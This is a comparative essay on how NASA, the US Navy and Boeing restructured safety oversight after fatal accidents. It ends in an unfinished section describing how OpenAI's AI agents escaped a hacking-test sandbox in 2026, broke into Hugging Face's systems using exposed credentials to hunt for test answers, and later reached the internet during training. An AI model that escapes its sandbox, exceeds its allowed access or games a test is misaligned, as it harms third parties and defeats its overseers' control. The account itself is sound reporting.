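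Michael Griffin became NASA's administrator in 2005 and abandoned the warrants after about a year. He kept the separation but moved the authority into the existing engineering organisations at the field centres. That authority now ran from the engineers assigned to a project, through the head of each centre, to the administrator.

Griffin explained the division of work in an email to NASA executives in 2006. Engineers would certify that the requirements were good enough for safe operation, the programme manager would certify that the programme had met them, and the safety office would certify that the manager was right. The programme manager could not change a technical requirement for safe operation. But engineers had no authority over what the mission should achieve and could only try to persuade the programme's managers or their superiors.

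Who could waive a technical requirement therefore changed twice.

| Arrangement | Who could grant a waiver | Who paid them |
|---|---|---|
| Before the loss of Columbia | The shuttle programme | The shuttle programme |
| The board's recommendation | The Technical Engineering Authority alone | NASA headquarters |
| Independent Technical Authority | Holders of individual warrants | An agency-wide pool |
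| Griffin's redesign | Engineering and safety authorities, each for its own requirements | Sources outside the programme |

The redesign was partly a response to the accident. NASA traced technical authority and the protection of dissenting opinions to the Columbia board, but it linked its 2005 change of governance to its plans for further human exploration of space.

Under NASA's later rules, only people with a formal delegation traceable to the administrator hold technical authority, and their funding does not come from a programme or project, according to the agency's answers to common questions on the subject. Projects can still pay for their own safety leads, but according to a NASA presentation, these leads support the process and have no technical authority. Under this rule, the official at Johnson could not have been the programme's safety manager while also judging it independently.

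### The Engineering and Safety Center

Someone with the authority to check a programme still needs a way to find out whether its analysis is right. NASA created the Engineering and Safety Center to supply experts who could investigate urgent or important technical problems at short notice. Under an early plan, the head of the headquarters safety office would have authority over the centre's policy and funding, could request an independent review and would receive the results.

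When engineers asked for pictures of Columbia's wing, safety officials had few means of testing the shuttle programme's belief that foam was harmless. A change in reporting lines would not have fixed this. The new NASA Engineering and Safety Center addressed it by letting safety officials commission their own analysis. But the centre only gave advice, and others had to act on it.

### The case for separation

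NASA still keeps programme and technical authority separate, an arrangement that *Office of Chief Engineer* describes as a system of checks and balances. NASA's training material, *Technical Authority Process*, gives production pressure as a reason for the separation. For a programme manager, the drawbacks of delaying a launch are immediate and certain, while the accident that a delay might prevent probably would not have happened on that flight anyway. Even a careful manager may misjudge this trade-off after many successful flights.

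The manager who chaired the mission management team during Columbia's flight was also due to oversee launch preparations for the next mission, STS-114. Treating the foam as a danger could have delayed that launch. The Columbia board considered this a conflict of interest that NASA should have avoided, no matter who held the job.

Separation also shifts the burden of proof to the programme. Before both accidents, managers asked engineers to show that a flight was unsafe, and the engineers did not have the data. If someone outside the programme owns the requirement, the programme has to ask them for a waiver and show that the exception is safe, so missing data counts against launching.

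### The loss of information and other objections

The most serious objection to separation is that people who check work they are not involved in know less about it. The board itself found that NASA's system safety engineers were cut off from mainstream engineering and had too little influence on design. It also noted that Naval Reactors makes the engineers who own the technical requirements responsible for safety, rather than outside overseers.

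Griffin's redesign partly answers this objection, because it gave authority to engineers who were already close to the hardware. But the board had warned that quality inspectors at Kennedy, who worked within the division that prepared the shuttle for launch, might become too "familiar" with the programme they were checking. The redesign also put the centres' directors in the technical chain of command. The directors do not run the programmes, but a centre that depends on programme work has an interest in keeping it, so independent pay protects the individual engineer better than it protects the centre.

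Another objection is that more checkers can mean less responsibility. The board complained that the launch reviews, in which every responsible party signed, in effect made nobody accountable. Under Griffin's scheme three parties certify a flight, and each might rely on the other two. He tried to prevent this by having each certify something different. The board also drew on Perrow's work on complex systems to warn that extra layers of protection can create new ways to fail. It expected the risk of error to rise at first, while old and new practices competed.

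### A disagreement that reached the administrator

The new arrangement was tested before flight STS-121 in 2006. In a column for NASA's staff, *From the Administrator*, Griffin described how programme managers decided to launch although engineering and safety officials were worried about foam from another part of the fuel tank. The officials appealed, and when lower levels could not agree, the decision came to him. He allowed the launch, and the crew returned safely.

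Griffin thought the process had worked well, and it clearly had in giving objectors a hearing they could insist on. In 2003, engineers' worries about foam did not reach the managers running the mission, whereas in 2006 a similar worry reached the head of the agency before anyone was in danger. But the separation of safety from schedule and budget ended with Griffin, who was responsible for all three and made the final decision.

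The shuttle's later record does not show whether the reform made it safer. Two of the first 113 flights ended in disaster. All 22 remaining flights returned safely, but there would have been about a two in three chance of that even if the risk had stayed at the earlier rate. NASA also changed the fuel tank and improved its cameras, so even a much longer safe record would not show how much the new structure had contributed.

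NASA reviewed technical authority again in 2018. *BSA Technical Authority Deep Dive* (2018) records decisions on how widely it should apply, how to handle dissenting opinions better, and the requirement for independent funding. The General Accounting Office had first urged NASA to fund it independently in 1990.

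## The US Navy: training, crewing and command after the 2017 collisions

In the summer of 2017, two US Navy destroyers collided with merchant ships, and 17 sailors died. Investigators found that tired and poorly trained crews had made basic mistakes. They also found that the commander who sent Japan-based ships to sea could in effect excuse them from certification, much as NASA's shuttle programme had granted its own waivers. Most of the Navy investigators' recommendations concerned training, equipment and procedures. Three years later, crews were more understaffed than before the collisions, and most officers on deployment slept five hours a day or less.

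### The collisions

USS Fitzgerald was crossing a busy sea lane off Japan on the night of 17 June when the container ship ACX Crystal struck its side, killing seven sailors. The sailors on watch had failed to tell two nearby ships apart and had not properly worked out how close they would pass. Neither Fitzgerald nor ACX Crystal radioed the other. On 21 August, USS John S. McCain had just entered the shipping lanes of the Singapore Strait when its captain ordered the crew to split steering and speed control between two consoles. By mistake they moved the steering too, and the helmsman reported that it had failed. The steering had worked throughout, according to the U.S. Navy's *Comprehensive Review of Recent Surface Force Incidents* (2017). When the captain ordered the ship to slow down, a sailor slowed only one of its two propeller shafts, which swung it further into the path of the tanker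 Alnic MC. The collision killed ten sailors.

### What the investigators blamed

A serving admiral led the Comprehensive Review, which took 60 days and also covered a third collision and a grounding earlier that year. It found that the McCain collision happened mainly because the ship's leaders lost track of the situation in heavy traffic and did not follow safe practice, and because the sailors on watch did not know the steering controls well enough.

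In *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, gave the probable cause as the Navy's lack of effective oversight of the destroyer, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate bridge procedures. For the Fitzgerald collision, the agency cited the bridge team's failure to take early and substantial action to avoid the other ship, according to gCaptain's *NTSB Issues Safety Recommendations in USS Fitzgerald Collision Investigation*.

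The Secretary of the Navy had meanwhile ordered a second study, the Strategic Readiness Review. Its team examined conditions in the Navy over 30 years and reached its own judgements, according to the U.S. Navy's *Navy Releases Strategic Readiness Review* (2017). The team included retired admirals, junior officers and defence experts but no serving admirals. In testimony to Congress, the U.S. Navy (2018) summarised the review's conclusion that leaders had gradually accepted greater risk and relaxed safety standards to meet operational and financial demands.

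Defense News' *New SECNAV report criticizes Navy culture and top brass decisions* (2017) contrasted the strategic team's broad view with the Comprehensive Review's focus on tactical causes. The contrast is real, but the Comprehensive Review also criticised headquarters at length. It found that demand for ships in the Western Pacific had outgrown what the Japan-based force could supply. According to the Comprehensive Review, commanders had failed to notice the growing risk, whereas the strategic team held that leaders had accepted it. The two reviews also differed on funding. The Comprehensive Review found that, apart from crewing, funding for the Japan-based ships had not contributed directly, although shortages elsewhere in the Navy had put more pressure on those ships.

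Serving officers may find it harder to blame their superiors, which would explain the difference in tone. But the two teams also had different instructions, and the first had a list of specific subjects to cover.

### The recommendations by kind

The Comprehensive Review made 58 recommendations. The table sorts them by main aim and counts any that concern training, qualifications, postings, staffing levels or health as personnel fixes.

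| Kind of repair | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Personnel | 28 | Regular skills tests for officers; better simulators; mentors for captains |
| Process | 26 | Watch schedules that allow for sleep; reports of near misses; new radars |
| Structural | 4 | A permanent group to certify Japan-based ships; one headquarters responsible for the readiness of the whole Navy |

Several recommendations are hard to classify as either personnel or process because they combine training with certification. Two that redefine duties on watch might also count as structural, which would raise the structural share from 7 to about 10 per cent. Of the four clearly structural recommendations, one is only to consider changing who controls the Navy's repair yard in Japan.

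The Strategic Readiness Review had four main recommendations: make readiness a priority again, match the supply of forces to the demand, establish clear command relationships, and become a learning organisation. These are too broad to compare by number with the 58, but they differ in kind. The third is structural, and the first two would require the Navy to reconsider how much it should take on, which Argyris and Schön would have called double-loop learning. The U.S. Navy's *Navy Readiness Reform Oversight Committee One Year Later* (2019) gives a total of 117 recommendations after the Navy consolidated those from both reviews and several other reports.

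### People: charges, training and crew numbers

USNI Blog reported that the captains of both destroyers would face military criminal charges, including negligent homicide. Whatever they had done wrong, replacing them would not have solved the wider problem. In all four of the year's accidents, the Comprehensive Review found poor planning, fatigue, badly tuned radar and poor communication between the bridge and the combat information centre, where sailors track other ships. Those findings covered only ships that had accidents, but surveys found signs of exhaustion, stress and lack of sleep on 21 of the 22 ships based in Japan, and nearly all of those ships had at least one expired certificate.

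Better training was an obvious remedy. Three sailors on McCain's bridge watch were on loan from another ship, and two of them had qualified, on paper, the day they arrived. The officer giving the steering orders had joined two months earlier and had not attended the basic course for junior officers. The Navy's shore simulators could not reproduce a loss of steering. Enlisted sailors worked the consoles at sea but were exempt from the compulsory courses.

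The Comprehensive Review also found that ships had too few sailors for the work. Certain specialties on some types of ship were 15 to 20 per cent short, and between May and October 2017 the Navy lent 49 sailors from ships under repair to others that were deploying. Compared with the Navy's standard working week, sailors were sleeping 28 per cent less and spending 58 per cent more time on training and drills. Yet the only recommendation for a larger crew was a trial on one ship, with a similar ship for comparison.

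### Procedures: sleep, certification and controls

McCain's crew did not keep a fixed watch schedule suited to the body's 24-hour rhythm. The cruiser Lake Champlain, which had collided with a fishing boat in May, had such a schedule, but the rest of the ship's routine did not support it. The Comprehensive Review therefore recommended a policy that covered both the watch schedule and the ship's routine, with limits on how long sailors could work at a task.

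The review also found that certification failed to draw attention to problems. When inspectors assessed Fitzgerald in February 2017, they noted trouble with the bridge's communications in most of the exercises but did not mention the pattern in their summary. A ship could receive as many as 238 inspections and other visits in 36 months. The review recommended dropping the less useful visits and having the remaining inspectors give captains franker reports.

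McCain's bridge had no posted procedure for transferring steering between consoles. The review recommended that the Navy send every ship immediate advice on its steering system, and that it examine the design of the controls by March 2018. In the hierarchy that hospitals use, written advice would be a weak action because sailors have to remember it in an emergency, while a console that made accidental transfers impossible would be a strong one.

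### Who could keep a ship in port

A Navy ship normally goes through maintenance and training, earns certificates for different kinds of mission, and then becomes available for operations. If the crew of a Japan-based ship could not renew an expired certificate, they had to write a Risk Assessment Mitigation Plan explaining what was missing, how they would reduce the danger and when the ship would recertify. Senior headquarters were supposed to consider the plan before sending the ship to sea.

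By 2017 these plans had become a formality. In almost all of them, the stated cause was a lack of training time and the proposed remedy was to reschedule the training, which did nothing to make the ship safer in the meantime. The Comprehensive Review reports that completed certifications among Japan-based forces fell from 93 per cent in 2014 to 62 per cent in 2016. The average cruiser or destroyer in the Seventh Fleet, which commands US naval operations in the Western Pacific, spent 116 days under way in 2015 and 162 in 2016.

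The Seventh Fleet's commander assigned missions and, in effect, also decided when to use ships that lacked certificates. No independent body oversaw certification. Crews told the reviewers they thought their captains could not refuse missions, a problem that more training would not have solved.

The Comprehensive Review recommended cancelling every existing plan until inspectors had checked each Japan-based ship. It also recommended making Naval Surface Group Western Pacific a permanent headquarters that would maintain, train and certify these ships, so that those who used the ships would no longer prepare them. But none of the 58 recommendations explicitly gave the group the power to refuse a deployment, and withholding a certificate does not keep a ship in port if the fleet commander may deploy it without one.

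Senior officials took charge of carrying out the reforms. The U.S. Navy's *Navy Stands Up Readiness Reform and Oversight Council* (2018) announced a council to oversee them, co-chaired by Thomas Modly, the Navy's second most senior civilian. U.S. senators also proposed a Surface Warfare Enhancement Act, citing confusing chains of command as one cause of the Navy's problems.

### Sleep and crewing after the reforms

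*Navy Readiness* (2021), a Government Accountability Office (GAO) review of fatigue, crewing and training, reported that the Navy had issued a fatigue policy in 2017 but applied it inconsistently. GAO estimated from a 2020 survey that 14 per cent of officers had slept the recommended seven hours or more a day on their latest deployment, and 67 per cent had slept five or less. According to The Washington Times (2021), more than 80 per cent of the officers who responded said fatigue hurt operations.

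Crew shortfalls grew from 8 per cent in 2016 to 15 per cent in 2020, according to GAO figures in the Washington Examiner's *A sailor's life*. On a ship that needs 280 people, about the size of McCain's crew, that means 42 missing sailors instead of 22. The Navy's standard week assumes a 13-hour working day at sea. If 85 per cent of the crew do all the work, they each work more than 15 hours a day, which leaves less than nine for sleep, meals and everything else. A better watch schedule can give sailors those hours at a sensible time of day, but it cannot give them more time off.

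The Navy's figures understated the shortage because they compared crews with the posts it funded rather than the posts its own studies showed were needed. If a ship needs 300 sailors, but the Navy funds 270 posts and 256 people are aboard, the crew is 95 per cent complete measured against funded posts and 85 per cent complete measured against need. A manager who sees only the first figure has little reason to reduce the ship's missions.

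By the time of a follow-up audit, the Navy had carried out four of GAO's eight 2021 recommendations. It had told ships to collect data on fatigue, changed its reports to compare crews with the required posts, and set crewing targets based on risk. These sensible changes to procedure measure the shortage more accurately but do not end it. Military Times reported in *Watchdog surface fleet sailors still not getting enough sleep* (2023) that officials were working on a 15-year plan to fill the crews. HSToday reported GAO's view that the Navy had made significant efforts on fatigue, but that the underlying shortage of qualified sailors would probably persist until the Navy committed to filling the posts.

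A later GAO audit, based on records for fiscal years 2018 to 2023 and discussions with sailors and leaders from seven ships, found that even the Navy's crew numbers could be misleading. The Navy measures both "fill", how many people a ship has, and "fit", whether they have the right skills and experience. According to gCaptain's *GAO Urges U.S. Navy to Improve Ship Crewing Data Management*, the method of calculation counted some junior sailors as filling posts that called for senior ones. A ship could therefore appear well staffed while it lacked the experienced people who were supposed to train the others.

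### The case for training and staffing

There is a good argument that the Navy needed larger, more skilled crews more than a new chain of command. Both collisions involved errors that a well-trained, rested crew would probably have avoided. The Comprehensive Review found no cause in the physical condition of the ships' equipment. A 2009 Navy report had already linked the fleet's declining readiness to smaller crews and shorter courses for new officers.

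The Lake Champlain collision also supports this view. The cruiser was not based in Japan, so the arrangement for certifying ships based there cannot explain why an inexperienced bridge team turned it in front of a fishing boat. A comparison with submarines also suggests how much skill can achieve. Over two years, inspectors found an average of six faults in each submarine's navigation equipment and 35 in that of each cruiser, destroyer or minesweeper, although all had the same basic equipment. Experts credited the submarines' higher standards and skill, but they also pointed out that the Navy divided the work differently on submarines, where the same technicians operated and maintained the equipment.

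The command structure in Japan had also coped when demand was lower. According to the Comprehensive Review, the ships there could meet demand before 2015, and nearly all their certifications were complete in 2014. Contingency theorists would say the structure fitted its environment until the environment changed. A commander with enough ships can assign missions and protect training time with little conflict between the two. Fewer missions or more ships might therefore have restored the fit without any change in authority.

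### Why the repairs wore away

Somebody has to protect training when operational demand rises. The Navy cancelled 84 training events for Japan-based ships because of operational needs, and the Seventh Fleet held no scheduling conferences after November 2016. New courses and simulators would not have helped crews who had no time to use them. The Comprehensive Review expected ships to keep sailing without proper training and maintenance unless the Navy clearly separated responsibility for preparing ships from responsibility for using them. It considered ships in other fleets less vulnerable because those fleets had structural checks, but it did not compare accident rates to support this.

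Crew numbers fit the first part of this explanation better than the second. The Navy cut crews between 2009 and 2013, then spent money from 2014 to 2016 to increase them again. Numbers began to fall in 2016, before the collisions, and GAO's figures show that the shortfall kept growing afterwards. So this repair was undone at least once, though not mainly by the Seventh Fleet's commander. The Comprehensive Review lists inadequate funding, lower recruitment and rules on overseas postings among the causes. A separate certifier in Japan could not change any of these, but it could make the shortage harder for the Navy's leaders to ignore by refusing to certify undermanned ships.

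Extra training can make matters worse if nobody has the authority to remove other work. In a Navy survey that The Washington Times described, the three main obstacles to sleep were workload, required meetings and drills. GAO also found that the Navy had not accounted for the time sailors would need for its new training.

These audits cover fatigue, crewing and training across the surface fleet, so they cannot show whether the new arrangement in Japan has worked. Accident figures would also be slow to show this, because the Navy had only 12 major collisions and groundings in the decade before the review, four of them in 2017. Better evidence would be how often the certifying group refused a certificate, and what the fleet did after each refusal.

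A fleet commander may sometimes be right to send an uncertified ship to sea, for instance if no other ship can defend against a missile threat. A certifier who knew the state of the crew but not the threat would be badly placed to forbid it. One solution is to let an officer senior to both decide, and to put an expiry date on each exception. The commander could then still act in an emergency, but would have to keep asking for permission if exceptions became routine.

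## Boeing: reorganised safety oversight after the 737 MAX crashes

Unlike the Navy, which relied mostly on training and procedures, Boeing began by changing its structure. Within a year of the first of two fatal 737 MAX crashes, it had set up a board safety committee and a product safety organisation, and had announced that its engineers would no longer report to the business units. More than four years later, in January 2024, a door-sized piece of fuselage blew out of a new 737 because workers at Boeing's factory had not put back four bolts. Boeing had not finished extending its new safety system to that factory, and many of its employees did not know how the system worked.

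### What went wrong with the 737 MAX

One 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019. Together the crashes killed 346 people, according to Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Unveils Revamp to Deepen Safety Focus After Max Crashes* (2019). Boeing had added software called MCAS to adjust the new model's handling, but had left it out of the pilots' manuals. On both flights, MCAS relied on a single faulty sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down.

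The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American airliners, had delegated much of the assessment to Boeing's own employees. The FAA's engineers did not fully understand how powerful the software had become. In 2020 a committee of the House of Representatives also blamed pressure inside Boeing to compete with Airbus, cut costs and keep to the schedule.

### New reporting lines

In April 2019 Boeing's board appointed a committee to review how the company designed and developed aircraft. Its main recommendations, which Boeing (2019) announced that September, were structural. Until then, according to FlightGlobal, engineers reported within separate business units such as Commercial Airplanes, whose leaders also had aircraft to sell and deliver. The board wanted every engineer to report to the chief engineer, who reported to the chief executive. According to Boeing's *Chief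 Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2022), 50,000 engineers moved.

The board also set up a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee of directors to oversee safety in design, manufacture and delivery. Its first chairman, Edmund Giambastiani, was a retired admiral trained in nuclear submarines, the part of the Navy that the Columbia board had held up as a model.

A new Product and Services Safety organisation brought together safety staff from several units. It would review product safety, look into employees' anonymous concerns and investigate cases of "undue pressure". In a second announcement, Boeing (2019) said that Beth Pasztor would lead the organisation and report to both the board's safety committee and the chief engineer.

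Like NASA's technical authority, this arrangement separated engineers from the managers responsible for schedule and cost. But NASA's technical authorities could refuse a waiver, whereas the board asked Boeing's safety organisation to review and investigate, and did not mention a power to stop a design or a delivery. Pasztor would also be reviewing the work of engineers who had the same boss as she did, the chief engineer. Her reporting line to the board was therefore important, as it let her take a disagreement past him.

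The board then split the roles of chairman and chief executive, both of which Dennis Muilenburg had held. In Boeing's announcement, the new chairman, David Calhoun, said the board had full confidence in Muilenburg as chief executive. The board removed Muilenburg before the end of the year, and Calhoun replaced him.

### Boeing employees who act for the regulator

The FAA can authorise a company to do part of the regulator's work through an organisation designation authorisation, which Boeing has held since 2009. The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, an expert panel's report that Congress required after the crashes, describes how the arrangement works. More than 1,000 Boeing employees, known as unit members, approve designs, witness tests and inspect parts on the FAA's behalf. They must do this work independently of Boeing, but Boeing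 pays them and decides whether to promote them.

In 2021 Boeing separated the management of this unit from the design engineers and the business units. The following year it appointed an ombudsperson to advise unit members who had concerns about their work. The panel judged that the restructuring had left managers fewer opportunities to interfere with unit members or retaliate against them. However, managers could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings that decide who is laid off first. A unit member's company supervisor also took part in the annual audit of the member's work for the FAA.

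Some engineers in the unit told the panel that they had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. The written procedures also still described the old structure. If independence means freedom in reporting line, budget and career, Boeing had formally changed the reporting line but had done less to protect careers.

The FAA could also undermine its delegates in ways that no reorganisation inside Boeing could have prevented. The panel heard of cases in which FAA managers reached agreements with Boeing that overruled both the unit members and the FAA's own oversight team, without consulting either.

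In 2019 the FAA took back one task from Boeing's employees and had its own inspectors issue the final airworthiness certificate for each new 737 MAX.

### Four missing bolts

On 5 January 2024, a door plug blew out of Alaska Airlines Flight 1282 at about 14,800 feet as it climbed out of Portland, Oregon. A door plug fills an opening that some airlines use for an extra emergency exit. Eight of the 177 people aboard suffered minor injuries, and the pilots landed safely. According to the NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), the four bolts that should have stopped the plug from sliding upwards were missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft.

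The bolts were in place when the fuselage left its supplier, Spirit AeroSystems. In September 2023, at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, Spirit's mechanics had to redo some rivets beside the plug. Somebody removed the bolts and opened the plug to give them access. Boeing's rules required a removal record, which would have listed the steps for putting the parts back and called for an inspection. Nobody created one, although someone had noted in the factory's tracking system that any removal would need a record first.

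The next evening, somebody closed the plug without the bolts. Only the door team was allowed to close it, and none of its members were on shift. An inspector later signed off the rivet work after checking the paperwork but not the aircraft, where the interior wall already covered the plug. The NTSB never established who had opened or closed the plug.

Of the five door team members interviewed, four had less than two years' experience with 737 doors and had never opened a plug. The fifth had about 25 years' experience and usually did this job, but he was on leave on both days. By Reason's substitution test, blaming whoever opened the plug would explain little, because most of that person's colleagues had no more experience with the task.

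The instruction on when to create a removal record was more than 50 pages long and listed more exceptions than cases that required a record. Boeing had known for a decade that people did not follow it reliably, and had substantially revised it 11 times between 2013 and 2023. A Boeing vice-president told investigators that the company responded to each problem by clarifying or adding to the instruction, which made it more and more complex.

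Boeing also sent staff 12 alerts about the instruction between 2020 and 2023 and assigned them a training course on removals in both 2020 and 2022. Hospital investigators would rank most of these personnel and process fixes as weak. The FAA accepted Boeing's corrective actions, but 16 regulatory compliance cases between 2018 and 2023 involved problems with the instruction.

Burns and Stalker's distinction helps to explain why more rules did not work. Most jobs on an assembly line are the same for every aircraft, so written rules suit them, but opening a door plug was rare. The Renton factory recorded it on only six aircraft from 2022 until the accident aircraft was in production, while building at least 30 aircraft a month. The job therefore depended on workers who knew when the usual rules did not apply, and Boeing had few of them left.

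### How far the new structure reached

Boeing was supposed to find such weaknesses through its safety management system, a formal method for identifying hazards, judging the risks and checking that remedies work. It had agreed to adopt one in a 2015 settlement with the FAA, and after the crashes it promised to extend the system across the company. The FAA accepted the system in 2020. When the plug blew out, Boeing had still not fully introduced it on the 737 production line and was aiming to do so in 2025.

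The NTSB interviewed 15 people who worked on or managed the line, including some of Spirit's contractors. None of them could explain what a safety management system was. FAA inspectors had not audited Boeing's system, because it was voluntary and they had no guidance on how to oversee it.

However, the system had detected part of the problem. In June 2023, three months before somebody opened the plug, Boeing began a formal risk assessment of part removals because of recurring trouble with the instruction. The assessment was still unfinished when the accident happened seven months after it began. By then Boeing was also assessing the risks of poor training.

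Boeing's workforce became less experienced, partly because of the two crashes, and the company never assessed the risk this posed. Before 2018 it built about 52 737s a month. After the crashes it cut production and stopped hiring, and many of its older workers left during the pandemic. From 2022 it hired quickly to raise output again, and many of the new workers had never worked in manufacturing. One executive estimated that the share of employees on the 737 programme with more than ten years' experience had fallen from about half to between 25 and 30 per cent in a decade.

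Before raising production, Boeing checked whether it had enough parts and people. According to the NTSB, this check did not consider hazards in the way a full safety assessment would have. Nobody outside production seems to have asked whether the factory could train people as fast as it was hiring them.

NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said the deficiencies should have been evident to both Boeing and the FAA, CBS News reported. The NTSB found that the probable cause was Boeing's failure to provide adequate training, guidance and oversight, and listed the FAA's ineffective surveillance as a contributing factor. In the year to September 2023, FAA inspectors recorded 68 alleged violations at Renton, but none referred to the instruction on removals.

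### What employees told the expert panel

The expert panel looked at the company more broadly. It first met in March 2023, ten months before the plug blew out, so hindsight about that accident cannot explain most of what it found, though the panel said that quality problems which became public during its work had increased its concerns. Its members read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, analysed seven surveys by the company and two trade unions, and held more than 250 interviews of at least an hour each with FAA staff and Boeing employees, from line workers to senior executives.

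The panel published its report in February 2024, with 27 findings and 53 recommendations. The FAA accepted all of them in its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), counting 44 recommendations for Boeing, seven for itself and two for both.

Managers described a "safety journey" to the panel and supplied policies that closely followed international standards, but many employees did not know what the safety management system was for or what part they had in it. The policies explained the duties of safety specialists, but the panel struggled to find guidance on what other employees should do differently. Boeing measured how many people completed its safety training but not what they learned.

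Boeing had also created a reporting channel called Speak Up in 2019. Employees doubted that it was anonymous and preferred to tell their managers, who did not always enter the reports into the system. A manager might also have to investigate a complaint from within their own reporting chain. Telling employees to speak up more often would not correct this structural fault.

The panel asked Boeing for measurements of whether the changes to the delegated unit had worked, but Boeing supplied none. The panel also saw no objective evidence of a commitment to safety that matched what Boeing said about itself.

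The panel's findings rest mainly on qualitative evidence, and it rarely said how many people held a particular view. Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which may have made them more guarded. Employees may also follow good safety practice without knowing the company's name for it. The NTSB found that some production workers could describe parts of a good safety culture, and most of those it interviewed did not consider the pressure to meet deadlines excessive. It planned a larger survey to test this but had to abandon it because of a long work stoppage at Boeing.

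### The second set of repairs

After the door plug accident, the FAA required Boeing to write a new plan for quality and safety. The comparison below covers the main changes after the crashes and after this accident.

| Kind of repair | From 2019 | From 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Personnel | New chief executive; safety training for all staff | New chief executive; structured training on the job; skills tests for suppliers' mechanics |
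| Process | Speak Up; a programme to record lessons for designers; the safety management system | Revised removal instruction; inspections at nine points in the build; redesigned door plug |
| Structural | Board safety committee; product safety organisation; engineers under the chief engineer; separate management for the delegated unit | FAA limit on production; purchase of Spirit AeroSystems |

Boeing's own part of the second plan deals much more directly with factory work. A new member of the door team must now watch each listed task, do it with help and then do it ten times under supervision. In June 2024 Boeing revised the removal instruction again, and now only people who have taken extra training can create a removal record. This should improve the records, but busy workers without the training could also be tempted to skip them.

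Redesigning the plug is the strongest of these actions. The new plug has extra devices to hold it in place if the bolts are missing, and workers cannot fit the interior wall until those devices are engaged. Like the forcing functions hospitals use, the redesign is a process fix.

Boeing also introduced a rule that an aircraft may not move to the next position in the factory with important work unfinished. Managers can make an exception if they assess the risk and have a plan to reduce it. The Navy had a similar rule for ships without certificates, and its plans for reducing risk became a formality. Whether Boeing's rule lasts will probably depend on who approves the exceptions and whether that person is also responsible for output.

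The FAA imposed the firmest structural change on Boeing. In January 2024 it stopped the company from raising 737 MAX production above 38 aircraft a month, so Boeing could no longer decide for itself to build them faster. The FAA also put more inspectors in the factories and met Boeing weekly to review its progress.

In December 2025 Boeing completed its purchase of most of Spirit AeroSystems. This puts the people who build the 737's fuselage and those who finish the aircraft under one management, which may make their work easier to coordinate. At Renton, one company had been repairing rivets while another was responsible for the door plug beside them, and one contractor described friction between the two workforces over the condition of incoming fuselages. If fewer fuselages arrived with faults, there would also be fewer reasons to open a door plug. But Boeing lost track of the bolts in its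 own factory, so the purchase would not have corrected the fault that led directly to the accident.

The FAA has since begun to loosen its controls. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume issuing some airworthiness certificates, in alternate weeks, and in October it raised the production limit to 42 aircraft a month. Other safety changes were due to take longer. In May 2025 the redesigned plug still lacked certification, and Boeing expected to start fitting it to new aircraft in 2026. Boeing has until 2027 to meet new federal rules requiring a safety management system, and the FAA's timetable for improving its own oversight runs to March 2028.

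### Ceremonial or incomplete?

The door plug accident can be read as a sign that Boeing's 2019 changes were for show, or were the wrong ones. The Air Current, a trade publication, interpreted the expert panel's report as showing serious flaws in Boeing's attempts to build a safety culture through reorganisation. In a statement, the Senate Commerce Committee called for safety management systems that existed in practice, not just in name.

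The best evidence for this reading comes from the delegated unit, where some engineers had new supervisors formally but not in practice. Rewards had not changed much either. The FAA panel calculated that product safety accounted for about 4 per cent of executives' annual bonus award for 2022. The board could also reclaim pay from executives who broke safety rules, but a penalty for serious misconduct gives them little incentive to delay an aircraft during routine work.

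Still, Boeing did move reporting lines, and the panel thought this better protected unit members, which a purely ceremonial change would not have done.

The other reading is that the structure was sound but did not cover manufacturing. The crashes came from a design that Boeing's engineers and the FAA had assessed badly, so the board's reviewers examined design and development. Engineers moved to a new chain of command, but the reviewers did not propose moving the mechanics, inspectors and production managers who build the aircraft. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone in Renton overruled an engineer who wanted to stop the work. Workers there lacked a clear instruction and enough practice, which a new reporting line for engineers could not provide.

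This reading fits the door plug accident better, but it understates Boeing's responsibility. The board's safety committee had been responsible for manufacture and production from the start, and the safety organisation was meant to review all aspects of product safety. Between January 2019 and April 2024, employees used Speak Up to file 35 reports about the removal instruction. So the structure covered the factory in principle, and Boeing had information about the danger, but in four years it did not produce a repair that worked.

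Boeing is now extending its safety system to the factory, which is a suitable remedy if the structure was only incomplete. If the structure was too weak, someone independent of production also needs the power to slow the line when the workforce is not ready. The FAA has limited production since January 2024. As it raises that limit, Boeing will have to decide who inside the company can slow the line.

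## OpenAI: responses to its agents' break-ins in 2026

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI responded mostly by changing its procedures. It isolated its research systems more strictly, monitored its models more widely and halted some training while it made these changes. In September another of its models reached the internet during training, but this time a monitor caught it. Eight days later OpenAI proposed letting each of several senior managers veto a training run, which would be a structural change.

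### The break-in at Hugging Face

The models were running as agents, able to use software tools and work through a long task without a person directing each step. Their task was ExploitGym, a test in which a model tries to find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran it in a sandbox, an environment with no direct connection to the internet, and switched off some of the usual safeguards so that the results would show the models' full abilities.

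OpenAI explained what happened next in a technical report that August. The agents could reach an internal service that supplied software packages, and from 8 July they used flaws in that service to get onto the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face, whose website hosts AI models and datasets, might hold answers to the test. Between 11 and 13 July they took over parts of Hugging Face's systems, using weaknesses in those systems and login details that some users had left exposed online, and downloaded four private code repositories. A research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already available to customers, did the rest.

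Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent system had attacked it. The company had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but did not know which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to connect the attack to its own agents on 20 July, and it said so publicly on 21 July.

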